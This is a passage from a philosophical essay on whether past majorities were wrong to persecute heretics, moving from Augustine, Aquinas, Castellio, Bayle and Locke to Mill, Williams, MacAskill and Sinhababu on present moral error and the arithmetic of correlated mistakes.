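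On this version, Castellio might have been right in 1554, because he was accusing the people of Geneva of breaking their own rules. They claimed to follow a teacher who told them to love their enemies, and Castellio argued that burning a man alive was incompatible with that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar defence of relativism, in which the abolition of American slavery counts as progress because people came to accept what their existing values implied.

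But Calvin could appeal to Genevan standards too, including the belief that rulers must protect true worship. The relativist then needs a way to decide which standard is more fundamental. If most Genevans decide, the relativist is relying on majority opinion again. If the answer is whatever reasonable and well-informed Genevans would accept, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fairly asks why the opinions of reasonable and well-informed people elsewhere don't count. Counting those opinions would bring the relativist much closer to moral realism.

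Some societies may also have had cruel standards even at the most basic level. Smyth's example is the ancient Babylonians, who drowned women for adultery. If no more basic standard in their code condemned this, the relativist has to say it was right for them to do it, and Smyth observes that even committed relativists are reluctant to say so.

Relativists who accept the more careful version can therefore condemn some past persecution, but only by admitting that a majority can be wrong about its own society's morality. That admission is enough for step 3. A person doesn't have to be a moral realist to think that majorities make moral mistakes. The only relativists who can still deny this are those who accept the constitutive claim and its odd consequences for reformers.

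### Augustine on useful fear

The contradiction argument doesn't show which majority was wrong. Answering that requires looking at the reasons on each side, and the persecutors had better reasons than their reputation suggests.

The most influential came from Augustine, the bishop of Hippo in Roman North Africa. His opponents were the Donatists, who had broken with the Catholic Church a century earlier in a dispute over a bishop of Carthage. They agreed with Catholics about the Trinity, and their main offence was refusing to rejoin the Church, but Augustine thought the laws against heretics should apply to them too. He defended those laws in *Letter 93* (408) to Vincentius, who led a small group that had split from the Donatists.

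Augustine admitted that he had once thought Catholics should use only arguments, because force would fill the churches with people pretending to be Catholic. His colleagues changed his mind with examples. The first was his home town, which had been entirely Donatist and had turned Catholic out of fear of the emperors' edicts. By 408, he wrote, it detested Donatism so much that nobody would believe it had ever been Donatist.

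He also had a theory of why the edicts worked. Some Donatists already believed the Catholics were right but were afraid of their own side. Others had never bothered to look into the matter, had heard false rumours about what Catholics put on the altar, or had been born Donatist and assumed it made no difference. The threat of punishment gave all of them a reason to think again. Augustine did not believe fear was enough. He conceded that frightening people without teaching them "might appear to be a kind of inexcusable tyranny". But teaching alone often failed, because habit was too strong.

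Augustine compared the Donatists to a man delirious with fever who is running towards his death. A friend would tie him up, and the man would be furious at first but grateful once he had recovered. He concluded that coercion should be judged by whether it forces people towards something good or something bad.

Augustine developed the point in *Letter 185*, written to Boniface, a Roman officer. He distinguished the persecution that wicked people inflict on the Church from "a righteous persecution, which the Church of Christ inflicts upon the impious". In one of Jesus's parables, a host with room left at his table tells his servant to go out to the roads and hedges and "compel them to come in", and Augustine applied this order to heretics. He pointed out that Christ had struck the apostle Paul blind before teaching him. He also asked why the law should punish adultery but not sacrilege.

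The penalties he defended were fines and, for bishops and other clergy, exile. He praised the law against the Donatists for stopping short of death, so people who later cited him in favour of burning heretics went well beyond these letters. But he was less mild towards pagans. In the letter to Vincentius he mentioned that the emperors had made pagan sacrifice a capital crime, and he assumed that Catholics and Donatists both approved.

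Augustine's evidence is weaker than he thought. He quoted converts who thanked God for the laws that had frightened them, but people who face fines for leaving a church have good reason to say they are glad they joined. Even sincere gratitude wouldn't show that the Catholics were right, because the same edicts from Donatist emperors might have produced towns full of grateful Donatists.

The comparison with fever has a similar problem. Everyone can see when a man is delirious, and he agrees once the fever has passed, but in North Africa each church thought the other was deluded.

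### Aquinas on heretics and forgers

Thomas Aquinas, the leading theologian of the thirteenth century, went further than Augustine and defended the death penalty for heretics. In *Question 11. Heresy* of the *Summa Theologiae*, he argued that corrupting the faith is much worse than forging money, because faith gives life to the soul while money supports life on earth. He concluded that since rulers put forgers to death as soon as they convict them, heretics deserve death all the more.

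Aquinas thought the Church should be merciful at first and warn the heretic twice. If he remained stubborn, it should stop hoping for his conversion and, for everyone else's sake, excommunicate him and hand him over to the secular court for execution. Aquinas quoted Saint Jerome on Arius, the Alexandrian priest whose teaching about Christ had divided the Church in the fourth century. Jerome wrote that Arius was a single spark that set the whole earth on fire because nobody put it out at once.

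On Aquinas's account, heresy requires obstinacy, so a person who holds a false opinion but is ready to give it up is not a heretic. The Church forgives a heretic who repents for the first time and protects his life. If he relapses and repents again, the Church gives him penance but lets the execution go ahead, because other people might take up heresy more readily if they thought they could always escape execution.

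Aquinas also considered an objection from the Gospels. In another parable, servants ask whether to pull up the weeds in a wheat field, and their master tells them to let both grow until the harvest. If the weeds are heretics, this looks like an instruction to leave them alone. Aquinas replied that the instruction applies only where pulling up the weeds would also pull up the wheat.

Many people today would reject Aquinas's argument on the weak ground that forgers shouldn't die either. A defender of Aquinas could replace the forger with a man who poisons a city's water. If heresy really did send large numbers of people to eternal suffering, it would be hard to explain why a state could use force against the poisoner but not the heretic.

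The comparison also fails because a forger knows his coins are false, while a heretic usually believes what he teaches. Aquinas himself defined a heretic as someone who intends to follow Christ but goes wrong about what Christ taught. An assayer can prove to anyone, including the forger, that a coin is false, but in disputes over doctrine there was no judge whom both sides trusted. Aquinas gave that role to the Church, and chiefly to the pope, but many heretics denied that the pope had any such authority and regarded the Church as a party to the dispute.

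### Castellio and the burning of Servetus

Three centuries later, Castellio's case in *About Heretics* (1554) centred on the difficulty of judging doctrine. Jews, Turks and Christians all agree, he wrote, that a brigand is evil and should die, and nobody writes books to prove it. But Christians condemn one another as heretics over baptism, free will and the Lord's Supper. If those questions were as clear as the existence of one God, he argued, Christians would agree about them too. He therefore thought that Christians should put up with one another and leave the judgment to God.

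Even this argument against persecution relies on a form of the evidential claim. Castellio took wide agreement as a sign that a matter is clear and lasting disagreement as a sign that it isn't, but he wanted to consult a much larger group than the citizens of Geneva. The agreement about brigands that he thought God had written on every heart no longer exists, since many countries have abolished the death penalty for all crimes. This barely weakens his conclusion about heretics, which depends on the disagreement over doctrine.

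Calvin could have answered that disagreement doesn't prove that a question is obscure, because sometimes one side has read the evidence carefully and the other is lazy or proud. That is true, but each church said this about the others, so it couldn't help a magistrate decide whom to burn for heresy.

Castellio also argued that the burnings made Christianity look monstrous. He asked who would not take Christ for Satan if Christ himself pronounced the sentence and lit the fire.

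Calvin published a defence of the execution, and Castellio wrote a reply that was not printed until 1612, long after both men had died. In an exchange quoted by ST Network, Calvin says that ministers must bear the world's hatred with no weapon but patience, yet kings have a duty to defend true doctrine. Castellio answers that burning Servetus "is not to defend a doctrine, but is to kill a man". This line, his most famous, is a good reply to anyone who thinks an execution can refute an opinion. It is less effective against Aquinas, because he wanted to stop heretics from misleading other people, which execution can do, and did not claim to be refuting them.

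Calvin's colleague Theodore Beza answered *About Heretics* with a treatise arguing that magistrates should punish heretics. In a 1582 letter quoted by the historian Odile Panetta, the Flemish humanist Dominicus Lampsonius complained that Beza's theses on the subject were so intricate that he found nothing in them easy to understand.

### Bayle on what happens when every church persecutes

While Servetus was in prison, the Anabaptist David Joris sent the authorities an unsigned letter on his behalf. Joris asked how many people would be left on earth if everyone had the power to kill those they considered heretics. Jews, Muslims and Christians all thought this of one another, as did Catholics and Lutherans. Joris didn't favour complete toleration, and he would have let the city banish Servetus if he kept disturbing the peace.

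Castellio later made a similar argument in France, where Catholics and Protestants were killing each other. He accused both sides of ignoring the Golden Rule, according to Religion News Service, and warned them that "one should not do wrong in order that good may result from it."

The Golden Rule alone doesn't refute Augustine's case for coercing the Donatists. He could have replied that if he were on the road to hell, he would want somebody to frighten him off it, so he was treating the Donatists as he would wish to be treated. But he presumably would not have wanted the Donatists to frighten him out of the Catholic Church, however sincerely they believed they were saving him.

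Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant living in exile in Rotterdam, turned this into a systematic argument. In 1685 Louis XIV withdrew legal protection from French Protestants, after years in which his soldiers had bullied many of them into converting. Bayle's brother died in prison that year. Defenders of the policy reprinted Augustine's letters about the Donatists to justify it. Bayle responded with the *Philosophical Commentary* (1686–1688), a long attack on the use of "compel them to come in" as an excuse for force.

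Bayle argued that if God had commanded the true Church to compel people, every church that took the command seriously would have to use force against the rest, because every church believes it is the true one. Catholics would persecute Protestants in France, Protestants would persecute Catholics in England, and both would be obeying God as well as they knew how. Bayle imagined the emperor of China asking newly arrived missionaries what they would do with subjects who refused to convert. If they answered honestly, he would have excellent reasons to expel them.

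A persecutor can object that the command applies only to the true church, so the others have no right to act on it. This was Augustine's position. But people can follow such a command only by acting on their own beliefs about which church is true, so in practice it permits everyone to act on it.

Courts seem to raise a problem for Bayle's argument. Judges, too, can imprison only those they believe to be guilty, and they are sometimes wrong, yet few people conclude that judges should never imprison anyone. The difference, which Castellio noticed, is that witnesses and physical evidence can sometimes persuade even the friends of the accused, while Catholics and Protestants had no comparable way to settle whether Christ was physically present in the bread. Adding this distinction makes Bayle's argument much stronger.

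Bayle thought that people must follow their consciences even when their consciences are mistaken. This protected sincere heretics but seemed to protect sincere inquisitors too. According to a World Economic Forum article (2019), an argument meant to shelter the vulnerable "ends by condoning the most odious extremists". To avoid this, Bayle appealed to the limits of human knowledge, arguing that creeds vary so much that no group can be certain enough of the deepest truths to kill or exile others over them. He called difference of opinion "Man's inseparable Infelicity, as long as his Understanding is so limited".

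This doesn't imply that all religions are equally good. One of them may be true, and its members may even have good reasons for believing it. Bayle argued that such reasons are not good enough to kill for. A vote wouldn't have helped either, since Catholics had a majority in Paris and Protestants had one in London.

### Locke and Proast on whether force can change belief

John Locke was also in exile in the Netherlands in 1685, when he wrote *A Letter Concerning Toleration*, which appeared in 1689. His best-known argument is that persecution can't save souls, because true religion consists of sincere belief. Threats can change what people choose to do, but people can't choose what to believe. A fine might get a man to attend a different church without convincing him that its doctrines are true.

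Jonas Proast, a chaplain at All Souls College in Oxford, published an answer in 1690. He agreed that only reasons and evidence can convince anyone. But he argued that many people are too lazy or prejudiced to look at the evidence, and that moderate penalties might make them look. Force could then help to produce belief "indirectly and at a distance". He did not want to burn anyone, and he thought that penalties severe enough to make people lie would defeat the purpose.

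Proast was right on this point. Augustine had described the same effect in his home town, where he said fear made people examine arguments they had ignored. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron also sided with Proast in a 1988 essay, noting that a government can't order people to believe something but can control which books they read. Locke's argument doesn't answer Aquinas either, because Aquinas wanted to execute obstinate heretics for the sake of other people, after the Church had given up on changing the heretics' minds.

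Locke kept up the dispute for the rest of his life, and his later replies were better. If the aim was to make people think, he asked, why did the penalties fall only on dissenters? Nobody proposed to fine the many members of the Church of England who had never examined their religion, while dissenters who had examined theirs for years would still be fined. The penalties evidently served to make people conform.

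He also asked which rulers could use this method. Proast answered that only those who supported the true religion could. Locke pointed out that every ruler thinks his own religion is the true one, so the kings of France and Spain would use Proast's argument against Protestants. He had already complained in the first *Letter* that rulers disagree about religion as much as anybody, so if people had to follow their rulers, their salvation would depend on where they were born. Locke was now arguing from reciprocity rather than psychology, and his position was much the same as Bayle's.

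The case against Augustine's fines and Proast's moderate penalties is therefore weaker than the case against burning heretics. All of these measures punished sincere people for their beliefs on the authority of a church whose claims were in dispute. But a fine can be repaid if the church turns out to have been wrong, while an execution like Servetus's cannot be undone.

### Whether this only repeats what most people now think

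A sceptic may suspect that Castellio and Bayle seem to win these arguments because modern readers already agreed with them. Most of these readers grew up in societies that had long since stopped punishing heretics. If they accept step 2 only because nearly everyone around them does, they are relying on majority approval to show that nobody should rely on it.

The contradiction argument avoids this circularity because it doesn't depend on the present majority being right. Step 2 still needs a defence, and the usual one is that the case against persecution came from minorities who could not have appealed to majority opinion. Castellio published *About Heretics* under a false name. Joris left his name off his letter, explaining that in such times "the pen is not to be trusted". Bayle and Locke also published their books on toleration anonymously.

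Augustine appealed to numbers when he mocked Vincentius for supposing that people in every nation had to seek out him and his nine or ten associates before God would forgive their sins. Vincentius had replied that Christians themselves occupied only a small part of the world. This was a shrewd answer, because a majority in one population can be a minority in a larger one. Augustine plainly enjoyed being in the majority, but he insisted that his real evidence was God's promise that the Church would spread to all nations.

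Having few supporters doesn't make anyone right. Vincentius had very few, and his group thought they alone deserved to be called Catholics. But the critics of persecution gave reasons that don't depend on how many people accept them. If Bayle was right that a command to persecute for the truth becomes a permission for every church to persecute, he was right even when hardly anyone in Europe agreed with him, and the support he gained later didn't strengthen his argument.

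The sceptic could accept all this and still say that people's confidence in an argument depends on who is around them. Augustine's life makes this worry harder to dismiss, because he began with something close to the modern view and gave it up after his colleagues showed him evidence. A reader in his place might have found that evidence convincing too.

We can reduce the worry by looking for objections that the persecutors should have accepted given their own beliefs. Augustine had worried about false converts before he changed his mind, so he had reason to be suspicious when converts under threat told him how grateful they were. Aquinas defined the heretic as someone who means to follow Christ, so he had reason to doubt that heretics were like forgers. Castellio and Joris shared Calvin's belief in Christ and the Bible, and they condemned the burning of Servetus within months of it or even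 beforehand. The philosopher Thomas Nagel has described cases in which the reasons were not yet available to people at the time, but this doesn't look like one of them, because Castellio and Joris did not need any later discovery.

These writers also disagreed with today's majority about atheists. Castellio thought everyone was right to abhor an atheist, and Locke would not have tolerated atheists at all, because he thought their promises and oaths could not be trusted. Modern readers who tolerate atheists apply the argument from reciprocity more consistently than Locke did.

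Some circularity remains. Castellio said that God had written the Golden Rule in the hearts of all, which also appeals to general agreement, and any moral argument has to start from something people already find plausible. But the persecutors accepted the Golden Rule too, so the critics were not relying on the agreement of a later majority. A sceptic who rejects even such shared starting points has no better reason to trust a majority.

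Step 2 is therefore well supported, at least for executions. Someone who still thinks Aquinas was right can reject it, but can't then defend majority opinion, because if he was right, most people in many countries today are wrong to reject the executions he defended.

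## From past moral error to doubt about present opinion

Suppose that majorities did approve of burning heretics and were wrong. According to the argument from heresy and blasphemy, if we are not relevantly different from those people (step 4), our own majority may be seriously wrong about something now (step 5). The strength of this induction depends on how closely our situation resembles theirs and whether anyone has counted the past cases fairly.

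### Mill on the errors of whole ages

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version of the argument in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). Blasphemy was still a crime in England at the time. In 1857 a court in Cornwall had sentenced a man to twenty-one months in prison for saying offensive words about Christianity and writing some on a gate.

Mill observed that everyone admits to being fallible in general, but few people admit that an opinion they feel sure of might be wrong. A man who distrusts his own judgment usually relies on the judgment of "the world", by which he means his party, his church or his class. It doesn't trouble him that he belongs to this world by accident, and that the same causes that made him "a Churchman in London" would have made him a Buddhist in Peking. Mill argued that ages "are no more infallible than individuals". Every age has held opinions that later ages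 found false and even absurd, so he concluded that later ages will certainly reject many opinions that are widely held now.

Mill's prediction gives step 5 only indirect support, because later ages can reject true opinions as well as false ones. He also needed cases in which people had excellent grounds for confidence but were mistaken.

Mill's most striking example was Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. Mill thought no ruler had ever had better grounds for believing himself the wisest and most virtuous person of his time, yet Marcus persecuted Christians. He believed that reverence for the gods held a fragile society together, and Christians openly aimed to end that reverence because of a story he could not believe. Mill concluded that Marcus had every excuse for punishing Christians that a Christian could have for punishing atheists. Historians have since questioned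 how much of the persecution Marcus ordered himself, but Augustine would have been almost as good an example.

The example counts against one reply to step 4, that persecutors were simply stupider or crueller than we are. Mill similarly argued that the high priest who tore his clothes at what he took to be blasphemy from Jesus was probably as sincere as the respectable, pious people of Mill's own day. Mill thought that most of those who shuddered at the priest's conduct would have done the same in his place.

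Mill then considered the objection that a government can ban a dangerous doctrine without claiming to be infallible, just as it can raise a tax or go to war without claiming to be. Governments have imposed bad taxes and fought unjust wars, but nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. People have to act on the best opinions they can form, and the mistakes of past persecutors don't excuse anyone from doing so.

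Mill answered that a government that bans a doctrine assumes much more than this. People can reasonably presume that an opinion is true when everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has succeeded, but the government assumes that the opinion is true in order to stop people from trying. Mill thought that only complete liberty to contradict an opinion could justify acting on it. Even Newton's physics, he wrote, would deserve less confidence if nobody could question it. Physicists were later able to replace it with a better theory because no law protected the old one.

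On this account, the confidence a majority deserves depends partly on how it treats its critics. If nine hundred people in the imaginary town flog anyone who speaks up for a blasphemer, they can learn nothing from the silence that follows, whereas they may hear what is wrong with their view if they let the other hundred argue. This suggests one way to resist step 4, because the people who burned heretics were also silencing their critics.

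But free discussion doesn't guarantee that a majority will correct its mistakes. Mill himself thought that on any matter that isn't self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging. He also thought that in England social stigma had become more effective than the law at suppressing unpopular opinions, because people who needed to earn a living could lose it by admitting to them. And some of those a majority might wrong, such as animals and people not yet born, can't take part in the discussion.

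### Williams on unnoticed catastrophes

Unlike Mill, Williams tries to estimate how likely we are to be wrong, for a particular kind of error that he calls a moral catastrophe. He sets three conditions for one. The wrongdoing must be serious, with any harm closer to death or slavery than to insult or inconvenience. It must happen on a large scale. Many people must also share responsibility for it, as people who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced shared responsibility for American slavery.

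By this definition the burning of Michael Servetus was not a moral catastrophe, because it killed one man. The inquisitor Bernard Gui handed over 45 people for burning in fifteen years, which is also far below the scale Williams has in mind. His candidates for a present catastrophe are practices that might seriously victimise about a million people a year, or do something comparably bad. Step 5 requires much less, because a majority could be seriously wrong about a practice that kills three people a year.

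Williams calls his first argument the Inductive Worry. Its central example is the Romans, who congratulated themselves on being civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had abolished human sacrifice. This was progress, but they still owned slaves and crucified people, and they had no idea how much moral progress remained. Williams thinks that we, too, can see how far our values have come without knowing how much further they have to go.

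Anyone who cites the end of heresy trials as evidence of our good judgment may be repeating the Romans' mistake. Williams adds that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

The Inductive Worry supports the conclusion that our society is probably wrong about something important. It doesn't follow that any given majority opinion is probably wrong. A student who has made at least one bad mistake in every exam so far will probably make one in the next, but may still get most of the answers right.

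In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay in Forethought's *better futures* series, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill go further and argue that most people since the invention of farming have lived amid a moral catastrophe, and that we do too. Unlike Williams, they count a large enough loss of value as a moral catastrophe even if few people are responsible for it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also list what people with different moral outlooks would regard as today's catastrophe. For opponents of abortion it is more than 70 million abortions a year, for environmentalists the destruction of ecosystems, and for most religious believers the fact that most people follow the wrong faith or none. These outlooks contradict one another, so they can't all be right, but if even one is right about its catastrophe, we are living through one. Only someone who rejects every item on the list can be satisfied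 with the present, and even they may have missed a catastrophe that isn't on it.

### The arithmetic of small doubts

Williams's second argument, the Disjunctive Worry, is that a society can go badly wrong in many ways and has to avoid all of them. It might be wrong about who matters morally, for example, or about how severely to punish criminals. Someone who feels fairly sure that each practice is acceptable may still have good reason to doubt that all of them are. This argument doesn't rely on history.

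Suppose a person is 95% confident that abortion is not a moral catastrophe, and equally confident about the current number of people in prison and 13 other practices. If the practices are independent, so that learning the truth about one gives no information about the others, the chance that none of the 15 is a moral catastrophe is 0.95^15, or about 46%. The person should therefore think there is about a 54% chance that at least one of them is.

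The result depends heavily on the assumption that the possible errors are independent. The table shows how the result changes for the same fifteen 5% risks when the errors are related in different ways.

| How the errors are related | Chance that all 15 practices are acceptable | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Average number of catastrophes, if there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 occur together or not at all | 95% | 5% | 15 |
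| Five independent groups of three, each all right or all wrong | 77% | 23% | 3.3 |
| All independent | 46% | 54% | 1.4 |
| No two can occur together | 25% | 75% | 1 |

The expected number of catastrophes is 0.75 (15 times 5%) in every row. When errors come in groups, a society is more likely to avoid them all, but if it makes any, it will probably make several at once.

Past moral errors seem to have come in groups. Many medieval people believed that the Church could reliably identify the doctrines that led to damnation. If they were wrong about that, they were likely to be wrong about heresy, blasphemy and apostasy as well. Similarly, if animals matter much more than most people think, then farming, fishing and animal experiments may all be catastrophes. In *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics*, Sevilla (2019) reports the philosopher's argument that past errors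 were correlated as well as widespread.

Williams considers only independent errors and errors that exclude each other, such as punishing the same crimes too harshly or too leniently. Errors that exclude each other move the total towards the bottom row of the table, which is one of his reasons for calling the 46% figure very conservative. But correlated errors move it in the opposite direction, and he doesn't show that their effect is smaller.

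His other reasons are better. He thinks a full list would have far more than 15 items and that some of the risks would be much higher than 5%. If 30 practices fell into ten independent groups of three, and each group carried a 5% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 40%, even though the errors within each group were correlated. There may also be catastrophes that nobody has thought to list. Williams's example is the possibility that each human brain contains a second consciousness that takes orders from the dominant one, which would mean that the United States has some 300 million unnoticed slaves.

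The blogger Bentham's Bulldog has restated both of Williams's arguments with a list of 12 possible catastrophes, including factory farming, falling birth rates, having children at all, and secularism that leads many people to hell. If secularism does lead many people to hell, the decline of religious coercion may have been part of that catastrophe, as Aquinas would have expected. The blogger suggests that even with a 90% chance of avoiding each catastrophe, the odds of avoiding all of them are low. If the 12 risks were independent, the chance would be about 28%.

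When the post appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that this method would make almost anything look likely. People are bad at estimating small probabilities. If asked about 12 unlikely disasters one at a time, they may answer 5% or 10% each time without noticing that these answers imply a much larger total than they would have accepted beforehand. The high total might then reflect how people answer such questions rather than how likely a disaster is.

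That is a fair objection to treating 54% as a measurement, but anyone who raises it must still make their own estimates consistent. To be 95% confident that all 15 of Williams's practices are acceptable, someone who treats them as independent must be about 99.7% confident in each. It is hard to see how anyone could justify that much confidence about abortion, prisons and the treatment of pigs. Feeling certain is not enough to justify it, since many people in sixteenth-century Geneva might have reported 99.7% confidence that heresy deserved punishment.

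### What Williams would have us do

Someone who is unsure whether animals matter might stop eating meat to be safe. Williams thinks hedging in this way against each possible catastrophe works only up to a point. A country that fights fewer wars for fear of shedding blood unjustly may be abandoning people it has a duty to rescue. Resources used to preserve the environment can't also be used to feed the hungry. It is also impossible to hedge against a mistake that nobody has thought of.

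He therefore recommends preparing for moral error in general. A society should try to discover its mistakes sooner, through research in ethics and the sciences and through public debate in which good ideas can spread. He thinks this is worth sacrifices on the scale of a war. He would consider a more austere way of life, less privacy so that researchers could collect more data, and less medical spending on the elderly and dying, if these measures would speed up progress.

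These proposals carry moral risks of their own. A later generation could easily count neglecting dying people for the sake of research as a moral catastrophe. Williams admits that such extreme measures might need reversing, but he thinks they may still be justified in the short run.

Williams's other recommendation, that a society should make it easy to change course, is more directly relevant to majorities. In 1861 the United States Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the matter. The states never ratified it. The Prohibition amendment did take effect, and it banned alcohol in the Constitution itself when it could have given Congress the power to do so. A later majority that had lived with the ban and decided it was a mistake could not have repealed it without the supermajority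 needed for another amendment. Williams prefers laws that expire unless people who have experienced them choose to renew them.

This fits Mill's answer about keeping opinions open to refutation, since discovering a mistake is of little use if the law prevents anyone from correcting it. It gives a majority another reason to avoid executions, which no later majority can reverse. But rules that are easy to change can also easily be made worse. A bare majority that can repeal a law against heresy may also be able to repeal the law that protects heretics.

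### Sinhababu's wider argument

Williams concludes that we are probably wrong about something. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism* (2024), the philosopher Neil Sinhababu argues that moral error has been so common that we should give up nearly all our moral beliefs.

His argument, like the contradiction argument, starts from the principle that at least one side in any moral disagreement is mistaken. People have disagreed widely about morality, so moral error must be widespread. He argues that where error is widespread, we should keep only beliefs that come from a reliable process, one that mostly produces true beliefs, as eyesight does in good light. But whatever process produces most of our moral beliefs must also have produced a large share of the errors, so it isn't reliable. He concludes that unless some other process is reliable, we should abandon our moral beliefs.

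One of his examples of disagreement comes from the end of the *Odyssey*. After Odysseus kills his wife's suitors, his son Telemachus hangs 12 servant women for insolence and for sleeping with the suitors. Characters in the poem seek revenge for many offences, great and small, but nobody thinks these killings need avenging, and they are part of a happy ending.

Someone might object that other people's mistakes don't show that *my* beliefs are false. Sinhababu replies that he has never seen his own appendix, but he believes he has one because doctors have found appendixes in other people. Similarly, since human moral beliefs in general are full of errors, he should expect his own to be full of them too.

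In *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions*, Sinhababu defines a process's truth ratio as the proportion of the beliefs it produces that are true. In the imaginary town, 900 people approved of the flogging and 100 did not. Sixty years later, those numbers are reversed. Over both generations, 1,000 people approve and 1,000 disapprove, so exactly half of the 2,000 opinions are true, whichever side is right. If a single process produced them all, such as absorbing the neighbours' feelings, its truth ratio on this question is 50%, no better than chance.

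Sinhababu needs disagreement to be widespread, because one reversal is not enough to discredit a whole way of thinking. He lists slavery, sexual morality, the treatment of animals and genocide, among other examples. But people also agree on many moral matters that are too dull to discuss, such as that it is wrong to trip a stranger for fun. If we count individual beliefs instead of famous controversies, agreement may be far more common than disagreement.

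Sinhababu answers that agreement can have an unreliable cause too. Perhaps every culture teaches that people should look after their elderly parents, but parents strongly influence what children learn about morality, and they would benefit from this teaching whether or not it was true. That is a good reason to be suspicious of this agreement. Explaining away every dull agreement this way would be harder, and Sinhababu admits that nobody can say precisely how much disagreement is enough for his argument.

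Heresy laws may also not be good evidence for him. Only disagreements about fundamental moral questions count, and people who share a moral aim can still disagree about facts, as when two doctors who both want to heal a patient disagree about whether a drug works. Aquinas's case for execution depended partly on the claim that heresy destroys souls, which is a factual claim, not a moral one. If that was Aquinas's only mistake, his moral judgment may have been no worse than ours.

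Sinhababu argues that such factual beliefs are often rationalisations. People read the moral views they already hold into a religious text, which is why the same text can support so many different views. This may be true of some persecutors, but it fits Augustine less well, because evidence about the effects of coercion had changed his mind.

For step 5, it matters less whether an error was moral or factual. Williams compares two people who advocate genocide against the Jews, one because he thinks it a just punishment for rejecting Jesus and the other because he believes in a Jewish conspiracy. The first is wrong about morality and the second about the facts, but both are engaged in the same atrocity. A modern majority could likewise approve of something terrible because it was wrong about the facts. Better information would reduce that danger, but Beckstead, as summarized by Sevilla, points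 out that we may not have discovered all the relevant facts or taken in the ones we have.

Sinhababu's argument proves more than most people who cite the heresy case want, because the unreliable process it describes belongs to human beings in general. These people usually want to show that majorities deserve less trust, so that a dissenter's moral judgment can prevail. But if the process discredits Calvin's belief that Servetus should burn, it also discredits Castellio's opposing belief. Step 2 of the argument, that the majorities who approved of persecution were wrong, is itself a moral belief, so anyone who accepts Sinhababu's conclusion must give it up unless it has special support.

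Sinhababu makes an exception for the belief that pleasure is good and pain is bad. He thinks people can tell this by attending closely to what each feels like, just as they can tell that an experience of yellow is bright. He therefore accepts a form of hedonism, on which we should believe that pleasure is good, along with whatever follows from that, and suspend judgment about other moral claims.

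A hedonist can say that burning a man alive is bad because it hurts him, but whether the burning was wrong overall would depend on its other effects. If it saved many people from eternal torment, the hedonist would have reason to approve of it. For a hedonist, then, the dispute with Aquinas would be largely a factual one about hell.

Even the exception for pleasure is controversial. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Joe Carlsmith says it is a bad argument that we have special access to the goodness of pleasure but not to other values. He argues that if value is something over and above the natural world, this claim doesn't explain how anyone could know about it. Sinhababu can avoid this objection because he suggests that goodness may simply be pleasure. But if Carlsmith is right that pleasure has no special status, Sinhababu's argument undermines all moral beliefs.

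A person can avoid these conclusions by denying that all moral beliefs come from the same process. Disgust at a blasphemer's words may be one way to form a moral opinion, and working out what would happen if every church followed the same rule, as Bayle did, may be another. Sinhababu admits that distinguishing the processes will take careful research. If disgust alone produced most of the errors, those errors are no reason to distrust Bayle.

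### Choosing which cases to count

Past majorities can look worse than they were because critics pick cases in which opinion has reversed. Suppose the majority in a town holds views on 200 moral questions, and their descendants reverse ten of them. If the descendants are right about those ten and the other 190 views are true, the ancestors were wrong 5% of the time, but a history of the ten alone would make them look far less reliable.

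This objection is strong against anyone who infers from the burning of heretics that majorities are usually wrong, but weaker against Williams, whose argument requires only one grave error in each society. He already assumed a 5% error rate when he calculated that 15 independent practices would give a 54% chance of catastrophe.

Opinions that have never changed may also be wrong. Bentham's Bulldog claims that we have no record of anyone proposing to abolish slavery in the first several thousand years of civilisation. A philosopher in that period who listed the moral questions on which everyone agreed could have included the permissibility of slavery and counted the agreement as a success. So although the town reversed ten of its ancestors' opinions, the ancestors may have made more than ten mistakes. They may also have made fewer, because the descendants may sometimes have abandoned a true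 opinion.

Choosing which past opinions to compare ours with is harder still. Suppose most people in a country approve of its long prison sentences. Their opinion looks doubtful if we compare it with past opinions about punishment, because majorities have often approved of punishments that their descendants considered cruel. It may look better if we compare it only with opinions in countries that had a free press and open trials. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Any opinion belongs to many groups, each with its own rate of error, and we can't tell from those rates alone which group to use.

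Philosophers of science face a similar problem. Past scientists had good evidence for theories that turned out to be false, so perhaps today's theories are false too. Sherri Roush, in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, replies that our predecessors' failures are relevant only if we resemble them in the ways that matter. "You cannot do a legitimate induction from properties of swans to properties of bananas," she writes. Today's scientists have different evidence and use different methods, and she thinks the pessimist must show that these differences don't make today's scientists more reliable.

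If Roush's standard applies to morality too, a critic who brings up heresy in a debate about prisons must show that similar thinking lies behind both opinions. The critic might point out that most people who approved of burning heretics did not expect to be burned themselves, just as most people who approve of long prison sentences don't expect to serve one. This resemblance gives some reason for doubt. It would be much harder to find a resemblance between approval of burning heretics and the belief that it is wrong to torture children.

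Roush also asks how to count past failures. If scientists have produced more theories in the last hundred years than in the previous five thousand, the early failures may be a small part of the total. Counting past persecutions raises the opposite problem, because it is easy to count the same mistake many times. Dozens of medieval kingdoms punished heresy, but they shared a church and learned from the same theologians, so their laws are closer to one mistake than to dozens of independent ones. Williams's claim that nearly every society has had terrible moral blind spots is less open to this objection, since slavery and conquest were also common in societies that had little contact with one another.

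Even with all these corrections, we have good reason to think that our majority is seriously wrong about something. Nobody can responsibly give a precise probability, because the estimate depends on which cases we choose and how the errors are related.

### Doubting everything and doubting something

Knowing that some of our moral opinions are probably wrong doesn't tell us which ones. Roush discusses the familiar puzzle of how an author can believe every sentence in her book while admitting in the preface that it probably contains a mistake. If she is 95% confident in each of 59 independent claims, she should be only about 5% confident that all of them are true, so she can reasonably believe each claim while being nearly certain that at least one is false.

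A citizen can be in the same position. She can expect her society to be committing some grave wrong and still have good reason, for each practice she supports, to think it acceptable. But this doesn't justify ignoring the error she expects. Roush accepts that evidence of our own unreliability can give us reason to be less confident in particular beliefs, provided it really is evidence about us.

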